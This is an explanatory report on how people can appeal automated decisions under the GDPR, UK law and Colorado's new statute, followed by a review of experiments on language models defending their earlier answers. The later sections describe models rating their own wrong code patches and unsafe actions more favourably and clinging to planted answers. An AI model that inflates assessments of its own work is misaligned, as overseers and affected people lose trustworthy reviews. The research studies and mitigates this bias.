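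There are three exceptions. A company may decide by automation alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

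Marta's bank would probably rely on the contract exception, because she was applying for a loan. She could then send in the car lender's closing statement and insist that a human review it. But Article 22 doesn't specify what that person must read, or require that they had no part in setting up the system.

The word "solely" in Article 22 also leaves a gap. If a clerk with real power to approve the loan looks at Marta's file before the refusal goes out, Article 22 and its safeguards no longer apply. If the clerk worked from the AI system's summary and missed the car loan, Marta could still use the GDPR's right of access to see her data, but Article 22 would not entitle her to have a second person review the decision.

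The EU's Court of Justice has closed a different gap. Many lenders buy credit scores from a credit bureau, which could argue that it only supplies a number and that the lender makes the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA, the court ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company using the score "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore applies to the bureau as well as the lender. This should ease the problem of missing evidence that Piernot and Jankov describe, because the bureau knows how it calculated the score and the lender may not.

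### What the company has to explain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and expected consequences. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. As Rijo summarises the ruling, a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim before the competent authority or a court rather than simply refuse.

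A reply that only justifies the policy won't satisfy the words "actually applied". Marta's bank would have to mention the 40 percent limit and how it compares debt payments with income. The ruling is less clear on whether the bank must also volunteer the individual debts it added up, which she needs to find the mistake. Her right of access to her own data may be the surer way to get them.

National courts have started to enforce these duties. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), opened a consultation on a 31-page draft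 about explanations. The draft covers the boundary between general and specific explanations and how far trade secrets can limit them.

These rights only help people who know about them. Days before that consultation, the AP published a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

### The Uber case

The AP also applied Article 22 to Uber, fining it 824,990,000 euros in August 2026 over the way it deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority took it over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

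*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarizes the findings of the Dutch data protection authority (AP). It was published by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customer reviews were too low. If the reviews stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers could not earn income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The AP found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. According to the AP, Uber has since stopped both violations.

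According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the system might flag a driver for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. The driver may have an innocent explanation in either case, such as a closed road or a sick passenger, and could give it if asked.

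Uber said its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the AP's finding about drivers with low ratings. It said only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings.

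The AP answered that no human had been involved in the decisions at all. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which cooperated on the case, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". Uber's reply about permanent deactivations doesn't address the lack of human involvement in temporary ones, which can cost a driver several days' income even when they are brief.

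A chance to dispute the suspension afterwards doesn't meet the requirement either. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said in the authority's statement, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." An appeal can correct a mistake, but under this reading of the law it can't make up for automating a decision the company wasn't allowed to automate.

The facts about permanent deactivations remain in dispute. In August, The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) noted that neither Uber nor the AP had published the full decision, so outsiders could not see what evidence the AP relied on. Uber has appealed the fine, and no court had issued a final ruling by October.

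### A human who only confirms

In an earlier case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 on claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. The question was harder in this case because Uber could point to employees. It said a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after the software flagged it.

According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, the court found that Uber had not shown its team's work to be much more than a purely symbolic act. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court found no case in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and used the conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), a group of London barristers, reported that the ruling overturned the lower court on this point. The court treated the decisions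 as solely automated.

The court also rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. According to Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, a court found in October 2023 that Uber had not complied. It ordered the company to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each additional day.

The judgment depended on what Uber could prove. To argue that its clerks really decide, Marta's bank would need records of what each clerk looked at, and preferably some cases in which a clerk disagreed with the system. The AP's draft guidance from March 2025 would similarly require human assessors to have genuine authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when a case calls for it.

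### Looser rules in Britain, and perhaps in the EU

The United Kingdom has moved away from prohibiting significant decisions made by automation alone. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. Companies may now make such decisions if they provide safeguards, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Under these safeguards, which resemble the European ones, people must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

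The difference would be small for Marta. A British bank would not need to show that its automated refusal fell under one of three exceptions, but she could still challenge it. The change matters more for people like Uber's drivers, who might lose their income first and get a human review only if they asked.

The European Commission proposed a similar change in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, which would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. The proposal would also state that a company may fully automate a decision even where a human could have made it. PPC Land observes that the analysis of the Uber case would have been different under that text. If companies no longer need to involve a human in the original decision, people will depend more on the review they get afterwards.

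Other EU laws add rules for particular kinds of decision. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act covers complaints about online platforms' decisions, such as removing a post, and platforms may not settle those complaints by automation alone. Article 86 of the AI Act covers explanations of individual decisions made with certain high-risk systems.

### Colorado's definition of a real review

Colorado's governor signed a new law on automated decisions in May 2026. It replaces a broader 2024 act that the state never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies whenever a system's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending.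 A bank therefore can't avoid the law by putting a clerk between the model and the applicant.

If such a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision in plain language, explain the part the system played and set out the person's rights. The company must also offer a simple way to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. A lender can combine this information with the notice that federal credit law requires, as long as the notice covers everything required.

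If the bank disclosed only categories of data, Marta might learn that it had used "existing debts" from "a credit report", which is true but doesn't reveal the car loan. To find out about the loan, she would need the Act's separate right to request her data and correct factual errors. She could then have the paid-off loan removed from her file. This right doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores, so Jonas could not demand that the bank correct his score of 0.69.

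Both could ask for what the Act calls meaningful human review. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence available. The reviewer may not "default to the system output" and must have enough information to understand the output's intended purpose, its material limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it.

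The requirement to consider primary evidence is the most useful of these for Marta. A reviewer who has her closing statement can't properly confirm the refusal just by rereading the figure of 1,500 euros. The requirement might also help Jonas if he sends in his new employment contract, though a company could dispute the relevance of a fact the model never considered. The law gives neither of them evidence of whether equally good models would disagree, which is one of the three kinds of evidence that can warrant a reversal. It also doesn't require anyone to show the reviewer the best argument against the original decision.

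The Act also has two exemptions that affect how banks might use language models. It leaves out tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review of administrative processing. It also doesn't count a use as a consequential decision if the system only summarises information and produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. A summary that left out Marta's closing statement could fall under these exemptions. Even with the duty to look at primary evidence, the reviewer would notice the omission only by going back to her documents.

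### Where the Colorado law stops

Companies must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender that refuses thousands of small loans a week will be tempted to argue that reviewing each refusal costs too much. A company may also withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it has done so, whereas the European court requires such claims to go to an authority or a court. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these rights, so Marta could not sue the bank for ignoring her request.

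The Act would probably not help some of the people in the European cases. Its employment provisions cover work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so they seem to leave out drivers who work as independent contractors. The Act also excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention, which was the reason Uber gave for many of its suspensions. It excludes content moderation too, so someone whose post a platform removed could not use it.

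Colorado's attorney general has to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, which should add more detail. A first draft, released in August 2026, would require a company to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, and a general reference to "internal policies" would not be enough, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The law firm Seyfarth adds that people could obtain the scores, rankings and inferences the company used about them, in a form that lets them judge whether to seek a correction or a review.

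The August draft would also have required the reviewer to be independent where feasible and, as MultiState reports, barred them from using the automated system to assist with the review. This ban would rule out one of the three jobs a bank might give its AI system in an appeal. It would protect the reviewer from a misleading summary, but read strictly, it might also stop them from rerunning the model on Marta's corrected debts, which is the quickest way to find out whether the error changed the result.

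These provisions may be dropped, since the state published a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on it on October 26. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses should have at least twelve months after the final rules before the duties apply, a grace period, or staged deadlines. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw's objection that such a promise doesn't bind future enforcement is fair, and it is also a reason for appellants not to count on early enforcement.

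An opposing comment, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, asks for more specific reasons. In it, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill gives the example of a job applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information". If the employer said that it had recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant could challenge the record, how the employer applied its requirement, or its conclusion. Thornhill also wants reviewers to record what they actually considered at the time of the review, which is the kind of evidence the Amsterdam court looked for and didn't find.

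The main laws compare as follows.

| Law | Who may appeal | What information they get | Who must review | Must the reviewer see more than the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) | People subject to a significant decision made solely by automation, where the company relies on a contract or consent | The logic actually applied, its significance and its consequences | A human, whose involvement must be more than a token | Article 22 doesn't specify |
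| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | People subject to a significant decision made solely by automation | Information about the decision | A human | The articles don't specify |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | People whom a decision in a covered field harms, if a system materially influenced it | The decision and the system's role; on request, details of the system and the categories and sources of data | A trained person with authority to change the decision, where commercially reasonable | Yes: relevant primary evidence, and the system's limitations and principal factors |

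### Deadlines, interim protection and wider repairs

A right to contest a decision can be of little use if the law doesn't say how the contest should run. Older procedures for other kinds of dispute are often more specific. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a customer who disputes a credit card charge can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates, and the company has to finish by a deadline. US copyright law reverses the order for online material, so a platform normally takes the material down after a copyright owner complains, and the person who posted it can then send a counter-notice to have it restored.

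Whether a decision takes effect before or after review determines who bears the risk of a mistake during the dispute. Uber's drivers bore that risk because they lost their accounts first. A procedure closer to the one for credit cards would have let them keep driving until someone had checked the alleged detours, though a company would reasonably want an exception for a driver who might be dangerous. In a comment, Thornhill asks Colorado for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending.

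Americans have a stronger basis for demanding a proper procedure when the government makes the decision. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* explains that the US Constitution's guarantee of due process often requires agencies to give people understandable notice and a chance to object. An agency that cuts someone's disability benefits on the advice of an AI system therefore has duties that a private lender doesn't. Brazil's 2018 data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions, and Kenya's data protection regulator adopted a requirement in 2026 that challenges go to a human with authority to reverse the outcome.

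Many US proposals have instead centred on audits and risk assessments of whole systems. An audit might reveal that a bank's files still list thousands of paid-off car loans, which Marta could never find out alone, but it wouldn't get her the loan this month. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people should have an impartial "second look" with published timelines, and that the remedies should correct the rules as well as the individual outcome. In Marta's case, the bank would approve her loan and then check why its records did not show the final payment.

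### Rules that developers write for their models

AI developers also write their own rules. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the two companies want their models to behave. Such a document may affect how a model responds when Marta objects, but it isn't a law she can invoke against her bank. It doesn't give her a deadline, access to her file or a human with power over the lending policy.

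Marta may not be the model's user. If a bank employee gives the model Marta's file and asks for a decision, the employee is the user and Marta is only the subject of the file. A rule that a model should be candid with its user would then protect the employee. Marta would benefit only if the bank told her about the model's doubts, or if the developer had written a separate rule for people whom the model's output affects.

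Abiri has a more basic objection to private rulebooks, which is that developers who adopt "constitutions" and safety rules that shape what people can say and see around the world exercise a kind of public authority that no political community has given them. He grants that private procedures such as Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, can make those decisions less arbitrary. But he thinks the board still can't explain why Meta should have so much power over public speech.

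Where a company can't explain every decision, Abiri suggests that it publish stable principles for the system, send short letters with reasons when the consequences are serious, and provide a predictable way to get a decision reviewed. Marta needs the letter and the review more than the principles. Even if the bank's principles were public, sensible and clear, she would learn only from the letter that the bank had counted the car loan.

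## Experiments on whether models defend their earlier answers

Once Marta learns from the letter that the bank counted the car loan, she can reply with the lender's closing statement. The bank might then pass her reply to the language model that refused her, in the same conversation. Several experiments test whether a model rates an answer more highly, or changes it less often, because the conversation presents the answer as its own.

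### Holding the case fixed

A model that refuses a second time may be defending its first refusal, but the first refusal may also have been right, or the model may have misread the file the same way both times. To detect a bias, researchers have to give the model the same case and evidence in two versions that differ only in whether an earlier answer appears as the model's own.

To test whether a language model defends its earlier answers, researchers can compare how it judges a case when its earlier answer is in the prompt and when it is left out. This comparison isn't possible with a loan officer, who can't forget refusing an applicant.

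Researchers have made an answer the model's "own" in different ways. They may put it in the assistant's part of the conversation or state that the model wrote it. The answer may be one the model produced or one the researchers planted. These choices strongly affect the results.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and Markeeva (2026; first released in July 2025) ran a two-turn experiment. In the first turn, a model chose between two answers to a question about a city's latitude, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice. In the second turn, the model got the question again, along with advice from another language model and a statement of how often that adviser was right. The advice supported the first answer, opposed it or was neutral. Only some of the second-turn prompts showed the model its first answer.

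The main model was Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Across the three kinds of advice, it changed its answer in an average of 32.5 percent of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was shown. When the advice opposed its first answer, the rates were 85.0 and 39.2 percent. When the advice was neutral or supportive, the model never changed its answer if the first one was shown.

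Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, the tendency to become more confident in an answer, and less likely to change it, because one has already given it. After they accounted for the advice, seeing the first answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier answer can be useful evidence if whoever gave it knew more at the time. Here the model had the same knowledge in both turns, so seeing its answer gave it no reason to be more confident.

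### How much the advice should have counted

A model that changes its answers less often isn't necessarily worse, since much of the advice was wrong. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared the model with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let p be the model's confidence in its first answer and a the adviser's accuracy. After opposing advice, the confidence should be

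p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose the model is 80 percent confident and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. Out of 100 such questions, the first answer is right in 80, and the adviser wrongly opposes it in 30 percent of those, or 24. The first answer is wrong in the other 20, and the adviser rightly opposes it in 70 percent of those, or 14. The adviser therefore disagrees 38 times, and the first answer is right in 24 of them:

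24 / 38 ≈ 0.63

The model should keep its answer but lower its confidence from 80 to 63 percent. If the adviser had agreed, the same calculation would give 56 / 62, or about 90 percent.

When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence, on average, 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. In this example, its confidence would fall by 43 points instead of 17, to 37 percent, and the model would switch to the other option. Supporting advice moved its confidence only 1.095 times as far as it should have.

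The formula also implies that an ideal observer changes its answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. With advisers who were right 50, 60 and 70 percent of the time, Gemma tended to switch unless its confidence was above 77, 92 and 96 percent, respectively. On a question with two options, advice that is right 50 percent of the time is no better than a coin toss.

The model therefore had two opposing biases. The figures below are its final confidence in its first answer minus the confidence Bayes' rule would give, so a positive number means too much confidence.

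| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Supporting | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Opposing | −0.300 | 0.086 |

With opposing advice, the model came closer to the ideal when it could see its first answer. This isn't a good argument for showing the answer, because the undue confidence from seeing it happened to offset most of the overreaction to the advice, and the two may not balance in another case. Still, hiding the refusal from a bank's model while telling it that somebody disagrees might make it too ready to side with Marta, and with Jonas as well. The model's confidence was most accurate when it saw neither its first answer nor an opinion about it.

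### Copying, anchoring and ownership

Kumaran and colleagues also tested simpler explanations, including that the model merely copied whatever answer was in the prompt. They gave it a very easy task, deciding which of two numbers was even, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5 percent of trials but its own right answer in only 8.8 percent, so it was clearly reading the question again. This is somewhat encouraging for Marta, whose case depends on simple arithmetic, but the model still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of trials on a task it could otherwise do almost perfectly.

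The researchers also tested whether the bias arose because text in the prompt outweighs what a model learned in training. They repeated the experiment with invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the relevant facts were in the text. The bias remained, with the model changing its earlier answer in 33.2 percent of trials when it couldn't see that answer and in 17.2 percent when it could.

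But the bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model. The rates were then 31.3 percent with the answer hidden and 33.2 percent with it shown, not a significant difference. At least in this experiment, the model stuck to an answer because the answer appeared to be its own.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also showed choice-supportive bias on the latitude questions. All of these models are now old, and they chose between two options, whereas a loan refusal comes with a file and written reasons.

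### Rating its own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied a task closer to a reviewer's work. They had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the same piece of work in different parts of a conversation. In their main test, a model wrote a patch (a small change to a program) to fix a reported problem in a real software project, then rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The researchers used the project's own tests to check whether the patch worked.

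The model rated its patch in three formats. In the baseline, the patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, the patch was in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same work more favourably in the previous-turn or same-turn format than in the baseline.

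Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated right patches from wrong ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose three right patches get ratings of 8, 7 and 6, and three wrong ones get 5, 3 and 2. The right patch wins in all nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 1. If the model rated all six patches two points higher, the right ones would still win every pair, and a reviewer could allow for the inflation by setting a stricter pass mark. But if only the wrong patches rise by two points, to 7, 5 and 4, the right patches win seven pairs, tie one and lose one:

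7.5 / 9 ≈ 0.83

No pass mark can then separate the two groups completely.

The results resembled this last case. The AUROC fell from 0.99 in the baseline to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, so the chance that a wrong patch outranked a right one rose from about 1% to about 8% and 11%, respectively. Ratings rose most for incorrect patches. These figures seem to be for GPT-5 rating its own patches, rather than an average over the ten models, though every model showed the bias in at least some settings. Models also tended to rate unsafe actions as less risky when the conversation presented them as the model's own.

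This pattern is worse for appeals than general leniency would be, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, and the model overrated its own work most when that work was wrong.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the security of its code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. Lee's small model, by contrast, corrected far more of its wrong answers when it could write a longer reply. The results may differ because Lee asked the model to answer a quiz question again, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating. Still, a bank shouldn't count on extra reasoning to make a model impartial about its own refusal.

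### Tests that miss the bias

The position of the patch alone did not produce the full effect. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats, presented as its own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across pairs of models, the bias was strongest when a model rated work it had actually produced.

The bias can reverse when models judge essays they did not write. In a test with a fixed set of such essays, seven of the ten models became harsher on average when the conversation presented an essay as the model's own. Claude 3.5 Haiku shifted most towards leniency, by 0.74 points on a ten-point scale, and Gemma 3 27B shifted most towards harshness, by 2.42 points.

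To check whether its model reviews refusals fairly, a bank might place a hundred old refusals written by clerks in the assistant's messages, as if the model had written them, and find that it catches nearly all the mistakes. This could easily mislead the bank, because the result is weak evidence of how the model reviews refusals it actually wrote. To test that, the bank has to let the model make the decisions first and then have it review them.

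### Whether a label is enough

In the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, telling a model "you wrote this" had very little effect compared with placing the text in the assistant's messages. They kept insecure patches in the user's message and varied only the stated author, and each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. However, a statement about the author was enough to remove the bias that Kumaran and colleagues had found.

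Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found that telling a model who gave an answer can strongly affect whether the model adopts it. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with a scale from 1 to 7, and recorded each model's preferred position. They then presented each dilemma again with a position the model had not preferred, described as the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to favour that position over its original one in 91 percent of trials when the prompt attributed it to the model itself, 44 percent when it was attributed to the user and 17 percent when it was attributed to another AI. Most of the effect came from the word "your". In a smaller test, GPT-4o adopted the position in 80.6 percent of trials with the wording "Note that your previous answer was" and in 13.3 percent without "your".

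The type of case may explain much of the disagreement. A model can judge whether a patch works by reading the code. A moral dilemma has no agreed answer, so the model has less evidence to use besides the claim that it has already taken a side. Nobody has tested this on lending decisions, but if the same holds there, a statement that the model refused Marta earlier might have little influence on whether it notices the paid-off car loan, and more influence on whether it thinks a fair lending rule should override the bank's policy.

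The age of the model also matters. Three of the older models adopted the supposed earlier answer in 80 to 100 percent of trials, compared with 12 percent for GPT-5.4, 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 42 percent for Qwen-3.7-Max. Once a model had adopted the planted position, it often kept it. When Wang and Koch followed up with an argument for the model's original view, seven of the eight models still favoured the planted position in 26 to 47 percent of these trials. If a bank wrongly labels a clerk's refusal as the model's own, the model could therefore defend a decision it would not have made.

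### The same answer from the user

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) came closest to replicating the work on position. They took multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, placed a possible answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They repeated this for all four options, including the wrong ones.

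All six open models tested were more confident in answers from the assistant's message than in answers from the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model tested, showed differences of 8 to 22 points. Because only one of the four options can be right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100 percent. The models were overconfident in both cases, but more so when the answers came from the assistant, with totals of 198 to 315 percent, compared with 135 to 243 percent when they came from the user.

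The size of the effect varied. On school mathematics problems, for example, the larger Qwen and Gemma models showed almost no difference on most measures. The cause is also harder to identify because the wording changed along with the position. When the researchers asked for a percentage, they referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Wang and Koch's results suggest that this change of word could account for part of the gap.

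The result counts against the idea that models simply flatter the user, because a sycophantic model should rate the user's answer higher, and these models rated it lower. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting an answer in the user's message to check how reliable it is. For Marta's appeal, the bank would paste the refusal into a new request as a document to check.

### Self-preference and the self-correction blind spot

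Self-attribution bias is easily confused with self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above text by others. Tests of self-preference compare a model's ratings of two different texts, while tests of self-attribution bias compare its ratings of the same text presented in two ways. Even with the author's name hidden, a model's own text still has a style familiar to it.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* measures self-preference with summaries of news articles. If GPT-4 gives its own summary of an article a score of 3.0 and Claude 2's summary 2.0, the normalised score for Claude's summary is

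2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4

and anything below 0.5 means that GPT-4 favoured itself. The three models in the study showed the strongest self-preference when the rival summary was by a human. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports similar favouritism when models evaluated job candidates, security software proposals and medical chatbots.

Such preferences may be harmless, because a strong model's text may be better. On hard questions, a model that votes for its own wrong answer may also just be guessing. A fair test compares how often a model votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for other models' wrong answers. When researchers applied this test to 37,448 queries, only 51 percent of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

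Self-preference seems to have played little part in the patch experiment. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*, the researchers report that models were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models' patches in the baseline format. The leniency appeared when the patch was in the assistant's part of the conversation. This helps banks, because they can change a conversation's format more easily than a model's preferences.

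The self-correction blind spot is a model's failure to correct an error in its own output when it would correct the same error from an outside source. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports that Tsui found an average blind-spot rate of 64.5 percent across 14 open models that don't reason before they answer. Tsui measured whether models correct an error, whereas Khullar and colleagues measured how they rate one. A bank's model could have either problem without the other. For example, it might give its refusal of Marta a low rating and still repeat the figure of 1,500 euros in the new decision.

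### Effects on related questions

An appeal usually raises more than one question. A bank's model might first decide whether an applicant's debts are too high, then whether her repayment record is good, and then whether her case deserves an exception. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) examined how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to a different one. He used 22 open models and 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. For each pair, he fixed the model's first answer as either "Yes" or "No", changed nothing else, and measured the effect on the next answer.

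The measure is a difference in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". Suppose a model answers "Yes" to the second question with a probability of 0.70 after a first "Yes" and 0.50 after a first "No". The difference is

ln(0.70 / 0.30) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 0.85

Armstrong traced most of this influence to one pattern in each model's internal activity, which was the same across topics. Removing the pattern left at most 17 percent of the influence. In the example, the difference would shrink to about 0.14, and the probability after a first "Yes" would fall from 0.70 to about 0.54.

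The first answer doesn't always influence the second in the same direction. In one small model, changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) reversed how the model used the pattern. A bank therefore can't correct for an early refusal by adding a fixed allowance in the applicant's favour. It also can't remove the pattern without access to the model's internal workings, which customers of the large proprietary models don't have. But it can ask the model each question in a separate conversation, so that a mistake about Marta's debts doesn't affect the assessment of her repayment record.

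### What developers and others have tested

Some developers test models for favouritism before release and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when the prompt says that Claude wrote it. Ratings shifted by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

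*The Quiet Bundling* describes a similar test of two coding agents. The researchers gave them 25 pieces of Python code with randomly assigned author names, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and a human programmer. The agents didn't rate code more favourably when it carried the name of their own company's product.

Both results are reassuring about labels, but Khullar and colleagues found that labels had little effect even on models with a strong self-attribution bias. A model could pass either test and still rate a refusal too leniently if it had written that refusal two messages earlier. A more informative test would place the model's own work in its earlier messages and compare its ratings with those it gives the same work in a new conversation.

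Newer models may be less biased towards their earlier answers. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) found that the bias depended heavily on the prompt and on how much context the model kept, and that it may be weaker in larger models. The newer models that Wang and Koch tested also favoured a supposed earlier answer much less. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which were recent when researchers tested them, still favoured work in the assistant's position. None of these experiments included the flagship models released in autumn 2026, so a bank using one would have to run the comparison itself.

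### Intent and new evidence

The experiments measure only differences between outputs, so they do not establish that such a model is proud or stubborn. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model uses its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it. On this account, a model in effect treats its earlier refusal as a sign that there were good grounds for refusing. Khullar and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the models were deliberately covering for themselves, but point out that the consequences can be similar anyway. The distinction does not help Marta if the refusal stands.

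A bigger gap for appeals is that these experiments include nothing like Marta's closing statement. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating of finished work and supplied no new facts. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the advice was another model's opinion with a stated accuracy. A closing statement changes the facts of the case, and a model that keeps its answer despite another model's opinion may still readily change it when given a document. In the latitude experiment, the model changed its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate, whether or not it could see its earlier answer.

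A bank could fill this gap with its own records. It would take old applications in which a clerk had found and corrected an error, put the error back, and let the model refuse them. Then it would submit the correcting document twice, once in the original conversation and once in a new one. It would also need a matching set of accurate applications with documents that shouldn't change the decision, because a model that approves everyone after any upload would score well on the first set alone. The model's tendency to drop correct answers under pressure needs separate experiments.

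### Running the second look in a fresh context

The simplest remedy is to have the model review its earlier answer in a new conversation. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.99 when it reviewed its own patches this way, matching the score of Claude Sonnet 4, another company's model, on the same patches.

Song tested the remedy more directly, with less impressive results. He had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 items, a mix of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed each one under four conditions: once in the original session, twice in the original session, in a fresh session with only the finished text, and in a fresh session with the text and the original instructions. Song scored each review with F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 percent and is higher when a review finds more of the errors and raises fewer false alarms.

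| Type of review | F1 | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished text only | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| Original session, one review | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Fresh session with the original instructions | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% | 22.7% |

The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not clearly better than a single review. Song excluded one of the three single-review runs because he could not confirm that its records were unedited model output. If he had included it, the fresh session would have been significantly better than the single review.

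The planted errors may also have made the original session look better than it should, because the model was not reviewing its own mistakes. Khullar and colleagues found the bias strongest for work a model had actually produced. Every version still missed more than 70 percent of the errors, so although a fresh context can make a model less partial to its earlier answer, it doesn't make the model a thorough reviewer.

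Whether self-review helps depends on the model. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found opposite outcomes when Claude and Codex reviewed their own drafts. It argues that this is most likely because the two models do different amounts of checking while they write. A model that has already checked its draft carefully has little to gain from a second review and may break working code.

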